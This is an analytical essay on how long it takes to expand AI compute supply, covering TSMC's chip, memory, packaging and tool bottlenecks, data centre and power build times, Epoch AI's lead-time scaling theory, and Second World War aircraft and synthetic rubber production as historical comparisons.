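The shortage is hard to measure. Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* cites a report that TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more AI chips, and adds that the company could meet only about a third of demand for its most advanced chips. That figure probably overstates the shortage, because customers who expect one have a reason to ask for more than they need, and several may be counting on the same future sales. Wei made this point on TSMC's July earnings call, saying that he believed what each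 customer told him but that "all the truth together is not a truth".

The shortage will probably last for years even after this discount. Wei expected supply to be very tight in 2027 and hoped the gap would narrow in 2028 and 2029. The bank JPMorgan is less hopeful. It expects demand for advanced chips to exceed supply even though it forecasts that TSMC will add two to three times as much capacity a year as usual. The forecast is for 117,000 more wafers a month in 2027 and another 175,000 in 2028, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年* (a Taiwanese news report on the forecast).

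TSMC had eager customers, high profits and plenty of cash, yet it couldn't get much new capacity running before 2028. That is good evidence that supply elasticity is low over one or two years.

### Faster ways to get more chips

TSMC told investors in January that it would focus on getting more from its existing factories in 2026 and 2027, because new ones could not help in time. One method is to convert production lines from 5 nm to 3 nm chips. Conversion is easier because the newer process reuses 85% to 90% of the tools and TSMC makes both kinds of chips on the same site in Tainan.

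Existing sites can change what they make fairly quickly. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, 3 nm chips rose from 25% to 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue, while 5 nm chips fell from 36% to 28%. Converting production lines probably explains only part of this shift, since prices and how fully existing lines are used also affect revenue.

But a converted line stops making its old product. Nvidia's B200 is made on the 5 nm family of processes, so converting those lines can reduce the supply of one AI chip to increase the supply of another, though newer chips do more work per wafer. The manufacturer also has to buy the remaining 10% to 15% of the tools, and a single missing type can delay the whole line. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade, which needs many new tools, takes longer, about two years.

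Raising yield, the share of chips that work, increases supply without extra wafers. If yield rises from 80% to 90%, the same wafers provide 12.5% more working chips. Going from 90% to 100% would add only another 11%. The largest gains therefore come early in a new process, when many chips still fail. TSMC is also trying to push more wafers through the tools it has, but when Wei gave an example of an improvement from using AI in its fabs, it was only 1% or 2%.

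Companies can save construction time by reusing buildings. TSMC plans to close two old fabs that process smaller wafers and use the space to support advanced production. It has also turned a former LCD factory into a packaging plant, which Tom's Hardware expects to handle more than 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026. But suitable buildings are limited, and companies that reuse them still have to wait for equipment.

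Customers could take their designs to Samsung or Intel, and JPMorgan says some have begun to consider it, but switching is slow. Wei estimated that customers need two to three years to learn to make full use of an advanced process and another one to two years to ramp up a product. He has an interest in discouraging them, but chip designs do depend heavily on the process used to make them. In October Wei also said TSMC was discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, provided that TSMC ran it. That would add another site, but the factory would still have to be built and equipped.

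TSMC can also shift some wafers from smartphone chips to AI chips, but this doesn't increase the total number of wafers.

### Separate queues for tools, memory and packaging

An AI chip needs logic dies, memory and packaging in fixed proportions, so the scarcest of the three limits how many chips the industry can finish. If suppliers can make enough logic for 1.5 million chips a quarter, enough memory for 1 million and enough packaging for 1.2 million, they can finish only 1 million chips. Doubling the supply of logic would not increase output. Adding 50% more memory would raise it only to 1.2 million, because packaging would then run out.

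The slowest part to arrive sets the lead time for the finished chips. If a funder pays today for extra logic that takes 12 months, packaging that takes 18 months and memory that takes 30 months, the extra chips arrive after 30 months. Spending more to speed up the logic would not make them arrive sooner.

The industry's account of its worst bottleneck has changed during the year. In January 2026, cloud companies told Wei that TSMC's silicon was holding them back more than electricity. In July, he said TSMC's tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. Nvidia expects the memory shortage to last until January 2028. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because companies buy different chips and hold different contracts. But a buyer who secures only one of the three (silicon, packaging or memory) can't be sure of getting more chips.

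**Tools.** Five companies (Applied Materials, ASML, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA) supply about 70% of the world's chipmaking equipment. Their lead times for key equipment have increased 1.5 to 2 times, according to press reports collected by TrendForce. Lead times for the tools that etch patterns into wafers and deposit thin films on them have doubled to 12 months.

For a new fab in Taiwan, this increase need not cause any delay. If the owner orders the tools when construction starts, they arrive about a month before the 13-month building phase ends. A lead time of 18 months would delay installation by five months. The equipment shortage most delays the quickest ways of adding capacity. A company converting an existing line, for example, has no building work to do while it waits, so the extra six months are all added to its schedule.

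Lithography tools are a separate problem because only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects demand to exceed supply for the foreseeable future, according to The Star's *Strong ASML, TSMC forecasts signal AI spending boom is intact* (2026). An analyst on TSMC's call noted that in July 2026 ASML announced an increase in its EUV capacity for 2028. That puts at least a year and a half between the announcement and the extra machines, and the fabs that install them then need time to ramp up production.

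Toolmakers can be held up by their own suppliers. In June, Wei said that TSMC was short of equipment for advanced chips and that toolmakers blamed a lack of components (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Six weeks later, TSMC's finance chief said he foresaw no bottleneck to the company's expansion, because it plans with toolmakers well in advance. Both statements can be true if TSMC has reserved most of the equipment it needs. A new buyer without reservations would probably wait much longer.

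**Memory.** Fabs in South Korea, home to SK Hynix and Samsung, took an average of 620 days to go from construction to production in VerWey's data. At that pace, a Korean memory fab started at the end of 2026 would begin production around September 2028. It would then still have to ramp up, and its memory dies would have to be stacked and tested. In the meantime, buyers without contracts have little to bid for, because up to 70% of existing memory capacity is committed to contracts of three to five years.

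Memory also depends partly on TSMC. Each HBM stack sits on a logic chip called a base die, and TSMC makes some of these dies on its 3 nm process. Memory makers and TSMC also buy tools from many of the same companies, so spending on one kind of factory can lengthen the wait for another.

Packaging capacity has grown much faster than wafer production. TSMC says its capacity for CoWoS packaging will rise by an average of 80% a year between 2022 and 2027, or about 19-fold. Its combined capacity for 3 nm and 5 nm wafers is growing by 25% a year, or about threefold over the same period. Packaging needs less precise equipment than printing the most advanced circuits, which helps explain why TSMC could put it in a former screen factory. This growth suggests that packaging is easier to expand than chip factories or memory, but it started from a small base and AI demand grew even faster.

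Wei therefore welcomed Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology. If Intel packages more chips, TSMC can sell more wafers. Packaging also requires substrates, the boards that connect the finished unit to the rest of the server. The chairman of Unimicron, a Taiwanese substrate maker, has reported that substrate capacity is severely constrained. In January 2026, TSMC was still applying for permits for its first packaging plant in Arizona, so making more wafers in the United States does not necessarily mean finishing more chips there.

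The flow of new AI compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, faster than any of these kinds of capacity. The rest of the growth comes from better chips and from AI companies taking a larger share of what the factories make. Chip designs can keep improving while the fabs are full, but AI's share of factory capacity can't rise above 100%.

### Why suppliers hesitate to build ahead of demand

Building factories early enough to prevent a foreseeable shortage is financially risky. A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion, and its owner must commit most of that before knowing what demand will be when it opens. Asked in January whether AI demand was real, Wei admitted he was "very nervous" and said that investing carelessly would be a disaster for TSMC. He spent months questioning cloud companies about their uses of AI and checking their finances. By October, TSMC was sending its own teams to inspect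 data centre construction and power supplies in the United States, to make sure its chips wouldn't end up in storage.

A simple calculation shows why a company might knowingly build too little capacity. Suppose one unit of capacity costs $40 million a year to own and, when busy, earns $100 million a year after running costs. It pays for itself only if it has at least a 40% chance of being busy, so the company will stop expanding once the chance of a shortage falls below 40%. A cautious company would stop sooner, because an empty fab could threaten its survival, whereas a shortage only limits its profits.

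If a customer promises to pay $20 million a year whenever the unit is idle, the company needs only a 25% chance that the unit will be busy. The memory makers' take-or-pay contracts work this way.

TSMC also earns much less than Nvidia from each additional AI chip. By Epoch AI's figures, TSMC receives about $2,000 for the logic dies and packaging in a B200, and keeps roughly $1,300 of that at its gross margin of about 66%. Nvidia sells the chip for at least $30,000 and pays about $6,400 to produce it, so it keeps at least $23,600 before its other expenses. Nvidia therefore loses about 18 times as much as TSMC on each chip that the factories can't make. As a result, Nvidia wants more spare capacity than TSMC would choose to build on its own, and has to offer purchase commitments to get it.

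TSMC could narrow this gap by charging far more during shortages, but it has decided not to. Wei said in July that raising prices four- or fivefold would put customers out of business, and that TSMC preferred to remain a trustworthy partner. Memory makers have let prices rise much further, and Wei cited one with an 86% gross margin. But their history of gluts makes them wary of assuming that high prices will last.

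After the surge in electronics sales during the pandemic, TSMC had idle production lines and shrinking margins, as Maruccia notes. The end of a boom is a greater risk for suppliers further up the chain. If chipmakers build too many fabs, they can stop ordering tools almost at once, while toolmakers still have to pay for their larger factories.

Concerns about AI safety could also make chipmakers cautious about expanding. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, warned in October that chipmakers would quickly feel the effects if AI labs slowed the development of new models (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026). Fears about AI had recently led to calls for the leading American labs to slow down. A manufacturer deciding in 2026 whether to build for 2030 has to consider that governments or the labs might agree to a slowdown,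 and even a small chance of one makes an extra fab less attractive.

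## How long data centres and power take, and whether bigger projects take longer

Finished chips are useless until they are in a building with enough power and cooling. A data centre usually takes less time to build than a new fab, but where the grid is most congested, the wait for electricity can be longer than either. If these waits are also longer for bigger projects, as one influential theory holds, the AI industry's growth should slow as it spends more.

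### From empty land to running chips

A developer first has to find land, get permits and arrange power. Builders then clear the site and put up the shell, and engineers install the electrical equipment, cooling and server racks. Epoch AI tracks this work through satellite images and permits. It normally assumes 150 days between a finished roof and the first running chips, or more if the cooling or power equipment isn't there yet.

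The large sites in Epoch AI's database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Much of that variation comes from how the sites get their power.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, estimated that a 100-megawatt AI data centre takes 13 months if it mainly generates its own power and 25 months if it mainly uses the grid. The paper took 23 American sites from Epoch AI's database, dropped three that had no start date, and averaged the time from the announcement or first land clearing to the first working phase. Some of those phases hadn't opened yet.

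Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these figures to 18 and 30 months for their final estimates, because queues for grid connections have grown since the earlier projects began and Epoch AI may tend to pick unusually fast sites. The increases are judgements, though people in the industry quoted 12 to 18 months for sites with their own power. They also assume that a site needs another year after its first phase opens to reach full capacity.

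| 100-megawatt site in the United States | Own power | Grid power |
|---|---|---|
| Average in Epoch AI's data, first phase | 13 months | 25 months |
| Final estimate, first phase | 18 months | 30 months |
| Final estimate, full capacity | 30 months | 42 months |
| Latest start for full capacity by the end of 2029 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2026 |

Epoch AI's usual range of one to two years for a data centre therefore fits the first phase better than the whole site. A safety funder who wanted a complete grid-powered site by the end of 2029 should have started by the middle of 2026. These times exclude the search for land and early planning. Specialist firms often do that work in advance and sell the prepared site, so a funder with money but no experience would probably do best to buy from one of them.

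### Waiting for power

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the time to first operation is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, averaged across the two kinds of site. For the United States, they assume a welcoming state such as Texas. For the Emirates, they leave out the effect of the war with Iran, which they think could add six months to a year. They have much less data for other countries than for the United States.

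Waits for grid connections explain most of the differences. Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected reported waiting times for new data centres, mainly from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The wait is one to three years in the United States as a whole, but up to seven in Northern Virginia, which already has many data centres. It is five to seven years in the United Kingdom and up to ten in the Netherlands. The average American project avoids the longest waits because developers choose sites where they can connect sooner.

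Power stations also have to wait for a grid connection. In 2024, the median American generating project of more than 20 megawatts waited 30 months for approval to connect, then took another 35 months to start commercial operation. That second stage took 11 months for projects completed in 2007. The two stages now total more than five years, so a new power source can take longer to complete than a leading-edge fab.

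Part of the delay is the wait for transformers, which reduce the high voltage used to carry electricity over long distances to a level that customers can use. Manufacturers make large transformers to order. Before the pandemic, buyers in North America waited about a year for one. They now wait more than two years on average and sometimes five. Remote sites may also need new transmission lines. The United States built 700 miles of these a year between 2017 and 2021, down from 2,000 a year between 2012 and 2016.

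Slow grid connections and scarce power equipment were still among the limits on data centre growth in November 2026, along with chip packaging and memory, according to Asianet Newsable's report on the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the IEA doesn't expect developers to build all of them. Many of the fastest projects have been in Texas, so American projects may soon take longer than the 24-month average.

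Many developers avoid the queue by burning natural gas on site, usually in turbines or large engines. This equipment takes one to two years to get in the United States, but larger turbines, of about 50 megawatts or more, now take two to three years or longer. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. Fuel cells take only three or four months, but cost far more.

On-site power also gets harder as sites grow. It works well for a few hundred megawatts, but contractors have little experience of supplying gigawatts this way, and the operator needs spare generators or batteries in case something breaks. Most companies use it temporarily, until the grid connection is ready. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, which started with gas turbines and will probably draw more of its power from the grid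 later.

Paying extra to get power sooner is usually worthwhile. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, opening a 100-megawatt American site a year late costs the owner $543 million, about 5.5% of the site's lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million.

A safety funder could lose much more from the same delay. The commercial owner still receives most of the revenue, but later, so its loss is small for a site that can earn nearly $200 million a month. A funder that needs the machines for the two years around the start of an intelligence explosion would lose half of that time if the site opened a year late. A funder with a deadline should therefore be willing to pay more than a cloud company for a site that already has power.

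### Colossus

The best-known exception to these timelines is Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis in 122 days. It opened in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100s. xAI had tried to arrange computing power for its Grok 3 model through Oracle's cloud, but decided it could move faster by getting its own chips.

Several shortcuts made this possible. xAI installed the machines in a disused factory instead of putting up a building, and brought in mobile gas generators instead of waiting for a large grid connection. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, it also ran turbines before it had formal air permits. A 150-megawatt grid connection later replaced some of the gas power.

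The chips must also have been in production before work began, since making and packaging them takes longer than the whole project did. The 122 days show how fast a company can install chips once it has a building and a willing supplier, but don't include the time needed to construct the building or secure the supplier.

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, better shows how quickly a fast developer can put up new buildings. Its first phase, with 147 megawatts of power, took 13 months. Permits caused almost no delay. The site's operator, Crusoe, applied on 11 January 2025 to run ten gas turbines, and the state approved them 11 days later.

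### The theory that bigger projects take longer

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that lead times rise with the amount invested. A lab that needs a few hundred chips can rent them, but one that needs millions may depend on factories that don't exist yet. They estimated the lead time at each scale:

| Main constraint | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
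| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From this they derived a rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. The rule fits the table well. A straight line fitted to the middle of each range, with renting placed at $30 million, rises by 1.0 year per tenfold increase, or by about 0.8 years if the new fab is excluded.

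Some of the individual estimates are rough. American power plants of 100 to 1,000 megawatts have historically taken two to six years to build, and Edelman and Ho chose the low end because AI companies can spend so much to remove obstacles. They cited Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, then expected in late 2029 or 2030, as a four-to-five-year project. More recent data from Epoch AI has Hyperion running the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about three years after its first entry in the database. Large sites open in phases, so the estimates may differ partly because they count different phases.

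Longer lead times would not slow growth much if investors were willing to pay for everything at once. Edelman and Ho think investors won't be willing, because nobody knows how much money additional compute will earn. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus cost nearly $10 billion. A thousand times as much would cost around $10 trillion, and a mistake that large would be ruinous. The economic model GATE implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result Edelman and Ho call dubious.

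They expect investors to build a larger system, see what it earns, and then decide whether to pay for the next one. If the first system takes a year to build and the second takes two, investors have to wait twice as long to find out whether the second was worth it, and can't order the third until they know. Lead times therefore slow growth most when investors insist on seeing results before they spend again.

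### Does the arithmetic work?

Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030. They forecast that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

On its own, the rule produces a delay of about 1.8 years rather than five. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 factors of ten, so the lead time should be about 1.8 years longer at the end than at the start. If OpenAI kept placing its orders on the original schedule, the trillion-dollar stock would arrive that much later, in 2032.

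To get to 2035, the delays have to add up. Suppose OpenAI grows in steps of 2.2-fold, each of which takes a year on the original trend. Each step raises the lead time by about four months. If OpenAI starts each step only after finishing the last, every step is late by all the lead time added so far:

| OpenAI's compute stock | Date on the trend | Extra wait in this step | Total delay | Date with delays |
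|---|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | Mid-2026 | None | None | Mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | Mid-2027 | 4 months | 4 months | Late 2027 |
| $160 billion | Mid-2028 | 8 months | 12 months | Mid-2029 |
| $350 billion | Mid-2029 | 12 months | 25 months | Mid-2031 |
| $770 billion | Mid-2030 | 16 months | 41 months | Late 2033 |
| $1 trillion | Late 2030 | 7 months | 48 months | Late 2034 |

(The totals use unrounded figures, and the last row covers only a third of a step.) The results closely match the published forecast, so Edelman and Ho probably used a similar method. Growth slows from 2.2-fold a year to about 1.3-fold by the end.

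The forecast therefore depends on the claims that lead times rise by a year for each tenfold increase and that the waits come one after another. Having the waits in sequence accounts for more than half of the delay. If investors paid for the next step while builders were still working on the previous one, the delay would be closer to 1.8 years. Fewer, larger steps would also reduce it.

Edelman and Ho think lead times could plausibly rise by "4 months instead of 8 months" for each tenfold increase, although eight months doesn't match the one-year rule in the rest of the essay. With four months, the delays in the table total 16 months, and the trillion-dollar stock arrives in early 2032. If the delays don't accumulate, it arrives only seven months late.

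The starting value matters just as much. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, according to Epoch AI. At $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, and allowing for some of the power going to cooling, that is roughly $50 billion of compute. The trend in the table gives only about $22 billion for that date. If the same calculation starts from $50 billion, the stock reaches $1 trillion earlier, in 2031, with all the accumulated delays included.

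### What has happened since

Epoch AI has published several growth rates that seem to bear on the theory, but they measure different things.

| What is growing | Growth per year | How closely it matches the theory |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending on compute | About 3-fold | Closely: one lab's compute, in dollars |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | About 4-fold | Closely |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | About 2.5-fold | Partly: the whole industry, including gains from better chips |
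| Computing power of the largest data centre | About 3.3-fold | Weakly: a lab can use many sites |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6-fold | Weakly: mixes the amount of hardware with how well it suits one task |

The theory is about how much compute a single lab can use. Edelman and Ho based their 2.2-fold growth rate on OpenAI's annual spending, which has since accelerated, and OpenAI planned to triple it in 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

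This is evidence against the theory, but it covers only the period when the predicted delay is smallest. In the table above, there is no delay at the first step and a four-month delay at the second. OpenAI's plans already imply somewhat slower growth in power. The company expected its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year in the previous two years.

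**Overlapping investments.** Investors have also been less patient than the theory assumes. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI later identified nearly $50 billion that lenders had committed to the build-out, much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged. That total included $15.2 billion for five data centres that nobody had started building. Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs' growth.

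Lenders wanted protection, so Google agreed to cover part of their losses if Fluidstack, which rents the five sites on Anthropic's behalf, stopped paying. On the separate loan for Anthropic's chips, lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part, which Broadcom guaranteed, and 8.5% on the riskiest part, which had no guarantee. Releasing the chip money in stages also limits how much lenders can lose, without making anyone wait to see whether the previous data centre was profitable.

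Investors could also judge demand by the revenue from chips already in use. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's more than tripled in a year to over $40 billion (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). If customers are competing for today's chips, investors can be fairly confident of demand for the next batch before it brings in any revenue. A fall in revenue could make investors cautious again, and the waits would then add up as Edelman and Ho expect.

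A lab can increase its total compute without each data centre taking longer if it builds several sites in parallel, provided that enough sites with power are available. Anthropic's five sites, built by different developers, have between 168 and 430 megawatts of server power each and 1.43 gigawatts together. Building them in parallel could give Anthropic more than a gigawatt in roughly the time needed for one site of a few hundred megawatts. This weakens the middle rows of Edelman and Ho's table but doesn't affect the last row, because all five sites need chips from the same few factories.

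Since August 2024, the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months and its power capacity every ten months, according to Epoch AI. Computing power has grown faster because newer chips do more work per watt. In late 2025, Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt-scale sites could take two years or less, at or below the bottom of the range in Edelman and Ho's table.

xAI's second data centre in Memphis gives a rare comparison between two sites built by the same company. Colossus 2 first appears in the records of Epoch AI in February 2025, with no chips running. It had the equivalent of 280,000 H100s by October and was due to reach 1.1 million in July 2026, after 16 months. The first Colossus took four months to reach 100,000. An elevenfold increase in computing power therefore added about a year, almost exactly as the rule predicts. This is only one pair of projects,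 and the first had an unusually easy start. But Colossus 2 also seems to have missed the target of a gigawatt in 12 months that Quartz (2026) reported.

The sites planned for the next few years suggest that growth will slow somewhat. If the computing power of the largest data centre kept doubling every seven months from Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100-equivalents, it would reach about 6.5 million by January 2028. The largest site Epoch AI lists for that date is Hyperion, with 3.7 million, which implies doubling about every ten months. Developers may still announce faster projects, but they would have to start almost immediately because little more than a year is left.

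**Growth across the industry.** The slowdown in chip sales after 2023 is weaker support for the theory than it appears, because it came before Edelman and Ho made their forecast and because 2023 was exceptional, with companies rushing to buy H100s after ChatGPT's success. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's earlier estimate that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 includes the 2023 surge, so it doesn't show that growth has slowed recently.

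Sales of computing power can also jump when better chip designs arrive. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, but only 65% more chips, according to Epoch AI. Edelman and Ho's theory is about the time needed to build more capacity, so gains from better designs can hide a slowdown in construction.

This applies even more to the 4.6-fold growth in capacity for running agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Epoch AI measures this capacity with an index that includes memory and the connections between chips as well as raw speed. Computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same year. The higher figure matters to anyone who hopes to buy AI labour because it better reflects how much work the machines can do, but it isn't evidence that lead times have stopped rising.

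### When the labs run out of other people's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the rest of the industry because other users had most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, they will have about 80% after five years. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than the world's supply.

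Lead times for fabs and memory should matter much more at that point, though money may run short first. The industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. To keep a lab's compute growing fourfold a year without taking chips from anyone else, the industry would have to more than double that spending every year, even as computing power gets cheaper. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers was already on course to overtake the money their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing.

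Edelman and Ho may therefore be right that growth will slow, but wrong to expect it so soon. When it slows depends on how long labs can keep taking chips from other users, and on whether lenders will keep financing new capacity before the last round has proved profitable.

Most safety funders' projects are too small to take longer because of their size. A $1 billion order falls between the second and third rows of Edelman and Ho's table, so its lead time is six months to two years. The lead time is this short only because other companies have already paid for the fabs and memory plants. A government programme worth $100 billion would need new factories of its own, so it would have to start years earlier.

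Chips bought shortly before an industry slowdown would also keep much more of their share of the world's compute than chips bought during the present boom. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the share held by a funder who buys chips and adds no more falls to about a sixteenth of its original level in three years. If growth slows to 1.3-fold a year, the share falls by only a little more than half over the same period.

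## How far urgency or automation can shorten lead times

Chipmakers build fabs at a pace that suits companies spending their own money in peacetime. A government that treated chips as a wartime necessity might build fabs much faster, and so might AI systems able to run construction sites and factories. If either could cut years from a fab project, funders who had made no preparations by the start of an intelligence explosion could still catch up.

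### American aircraft, 1938 to 1944

The best-known industrial effort to start late is that of the United States in the Second World War. Between 1939 and 1944, the value of annual American aircraft production rose 70-fold and its total weight rose 64-fold, an average of about 2.3-fold a year. The amount of AI compute added each year is already growing slightly faster, at about 2.5-fold a year, although part of that growth comes from better chips.

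The build-up began in 1938, when Britain and France were rearming against Germany and the American military was buying little. Britain ordered up to 250 Hudson bombers from Lockheed for $25 million, about ten times the company's annual revenue, and Lockheed quickly doubled its workforce. *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker, 2025), a study for the American defence think tank CSBA, notes that allied aircraft purchases that year were five times American orders.

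By 1940, Britain and France had ordered more than 6,000 planes for about $573 million. They had also put $72 million into American factories, and French advance payments doubled the floor space of Pratt & Whitney's engine plant in Connecticut. By one estimate, this investment brought the later expansion forward by a year.

In May 1940, as Germany invaded France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year, about 25 times what the country had built in 1939. A hundred days later, the military had ordered only 343, because Congress was still debating profit limits and tax rules for new factories. Banks were reluctant to lend for plants that might have no use after the war, much as memory makers now fear a glut. The government therefore paid for most of the expansion, and by the end of the war it owned about 90% of the country's aircraft manufacturing capacity.

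By the time Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the planemaker North American Aviation had grown from 3,400 employees to 23,000, and the War Department had completed 57% of its new plant construction, according to Hacker. In February 1942 the US government stopped civilian car production, which freed the country's largest industry for war work. Car companies went on to build 56% of the more than 800,000 aircraft engines the country made during the war.

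Car companies were slow to convert to war work. When Ford began making Pratt & Whitney engines, it had only about 10% of the tools it needed. Ford also built a huge new plant, Willow Run in Michigan, to make B-24 bombers. Drawings existed for only about 80% of the aircraft, and many were inconsistent, so Ford replaced all 7,500 with more than 20,000 new ones. Willow Run produced almost nothing for two years, and at one point the government considered taking it over. The plant eventually made about a bomber an hour, but by then the army wanted the larger B-29.

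Most aircraft took two to three years to go from the start of design to the fifth plane, and then more than a year to go from the fifth to the five-hundredth. As a result, nearly every model that the United States produced in large numbers was one that engineers had started designing before June 1940. Factory construction caused little of the delay, since contractors put up some factories in as little as 30 days. Similarly, the owner of a new fab still has to install the tools and raise the yield after the builders leave.

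Munitions output peaked in 1943 and 1944. The start of 1944 was about two years after Pearl Harbor, more than three and a half years after Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes, and more than five years after the first big British orders. Only the interval from Pearl Harbor makes the peak look like a late effort catching up, and it leaves out the factories and designs that were already under way. Military planners had expected the whole mobilisation to take 18 months. According to the army's own history, which Hacker cites, capacity did not rise until one to two years after Congress had paid for it.

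Some cheap preparations saved a lot of time. From 1938, the army placed small "educational orders" so manufacturers could learn to make its weapons before it needed them in bulk. The gunmaker Winchester estimated that its order for the M1 rifle saved a year when it later expanded production. Army officials also thought their earlier studies of how factories would make particular weapons had saved at least three months. Similarly, a safety organisation could run a modest cluster now so that its staff know how to use a large one later.

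### Synthetic rubber

The United States had an aircraft industry in 1938 but almost no synthetic rubber industry. It made 230 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941 and over a million tons in 1945, from 51 plants, according to American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*. This is probably the best historical case for a late start, because the country needed the rubber desperately after early 1942, when Japan conquered the parts of Southeast Asia that supplied 97% of America's natural rubber.

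A government committee foresaw the danger and in August 1940 recommended building synthetic rubber plants for 100,000 tons a year, at a cost of about $100 million. Jesse Jones, the official who controlled the money, thought this excessive and cut the plan to about 40,000 tons. In February 1941 he cancelled it altogether (Field 2025, *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*). That spring Frank Howard of Standard Oil of New Jersey, which held the American rights to the main process, warned that reaching large-scale production would take 24 to 30 months, whereas Jones's agency had assumed 18.

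The government revived the 40,000-ton plan in May 1941. By the time of Pearl Harbor, builders had started plants for the final stage of production but none for butadiene, the ingredient experts expected to be hardest to supply. Field calculates that after the programme settled on its basic design, it lost more than a year this way.

After Pearl Harbor, money was no longer a constraint. The government raised its rubber production target in steps to 800,000 tons a year, let the companies pool their patents, and later appointed a rubber director who could compete with other agencies for building materials. At a plant in Institute, West Virginia, nearly 7,000 men worked 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, and the plant shipped its first rubber on 31 March 1943, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia.

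Production caught up with demand in the second quarter of 1944, 28 to 31 months after Pearl Harbor. That is about the top of the range Howard had given in peacetime. Urgency let the country build a much larger industry than Howard had been discussing, but it didn't shorten the wait. Even the plants coming into use in 1943 dated from early decisions. Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* reported that the first 250,000 tons of annual capacity had all originated before the government reviewed the programme in September 1942.

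The country covered the gap with its stockpile. It held about 530,000 long tons of natural rubber at the start of 1942, enough for roughly 18 months, and rationed it. By the end of 1944, fewer than 94,000 long tons were left. Manufacturers still had to blend natural rubber into almost every synthetic product, so Field thinks the country would have run out if the war had continued into 1946.

Planners also lost time by choosing a cheap but unproven process. Most of the butadiene was supposed to come from petroleum, but many of those plants fell far short of their 1943 targets. Plants that used alcohol made up a third of planned capacity that year but supplied 83% of the butadiene, though theirs still cost about four times as much as butadiene from petroleum in 1945. The Rubber Survey Committee, which carried out the 1942 review, had asked for new alcohol plants immediately. Conversable Economist's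 *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good* (2026) relays the argument that using alcohol from the start would have been faster, but that construction should have started earlier whichever process the government chose. A late buyer of chips might likewise do better with an older manufacturing process that already has a high yield than with the newest one.

Urgency could not shorten the lead time for guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber and takes four years to mature. In 1930 Major Dwight Eisenhower recommended that the government subsidise 400,000 acres of it in case war cut off rubber imports, but Congress didn't fund a guayule programme until March 1942. It later authorised up to 500,000 acres. Farmers wanted their land back for more profitable crops, and most of the guayule was ploughed under before it had produced much rubber.

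### Growth before and after a demand shock

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, compares how fast production of various goods grew before and after a sudden rise in demand. A yearly multiplier of 1.25 means output grew by 25% a year. The last column divides the second multiplier by the first.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | After ÷ before |
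|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 |
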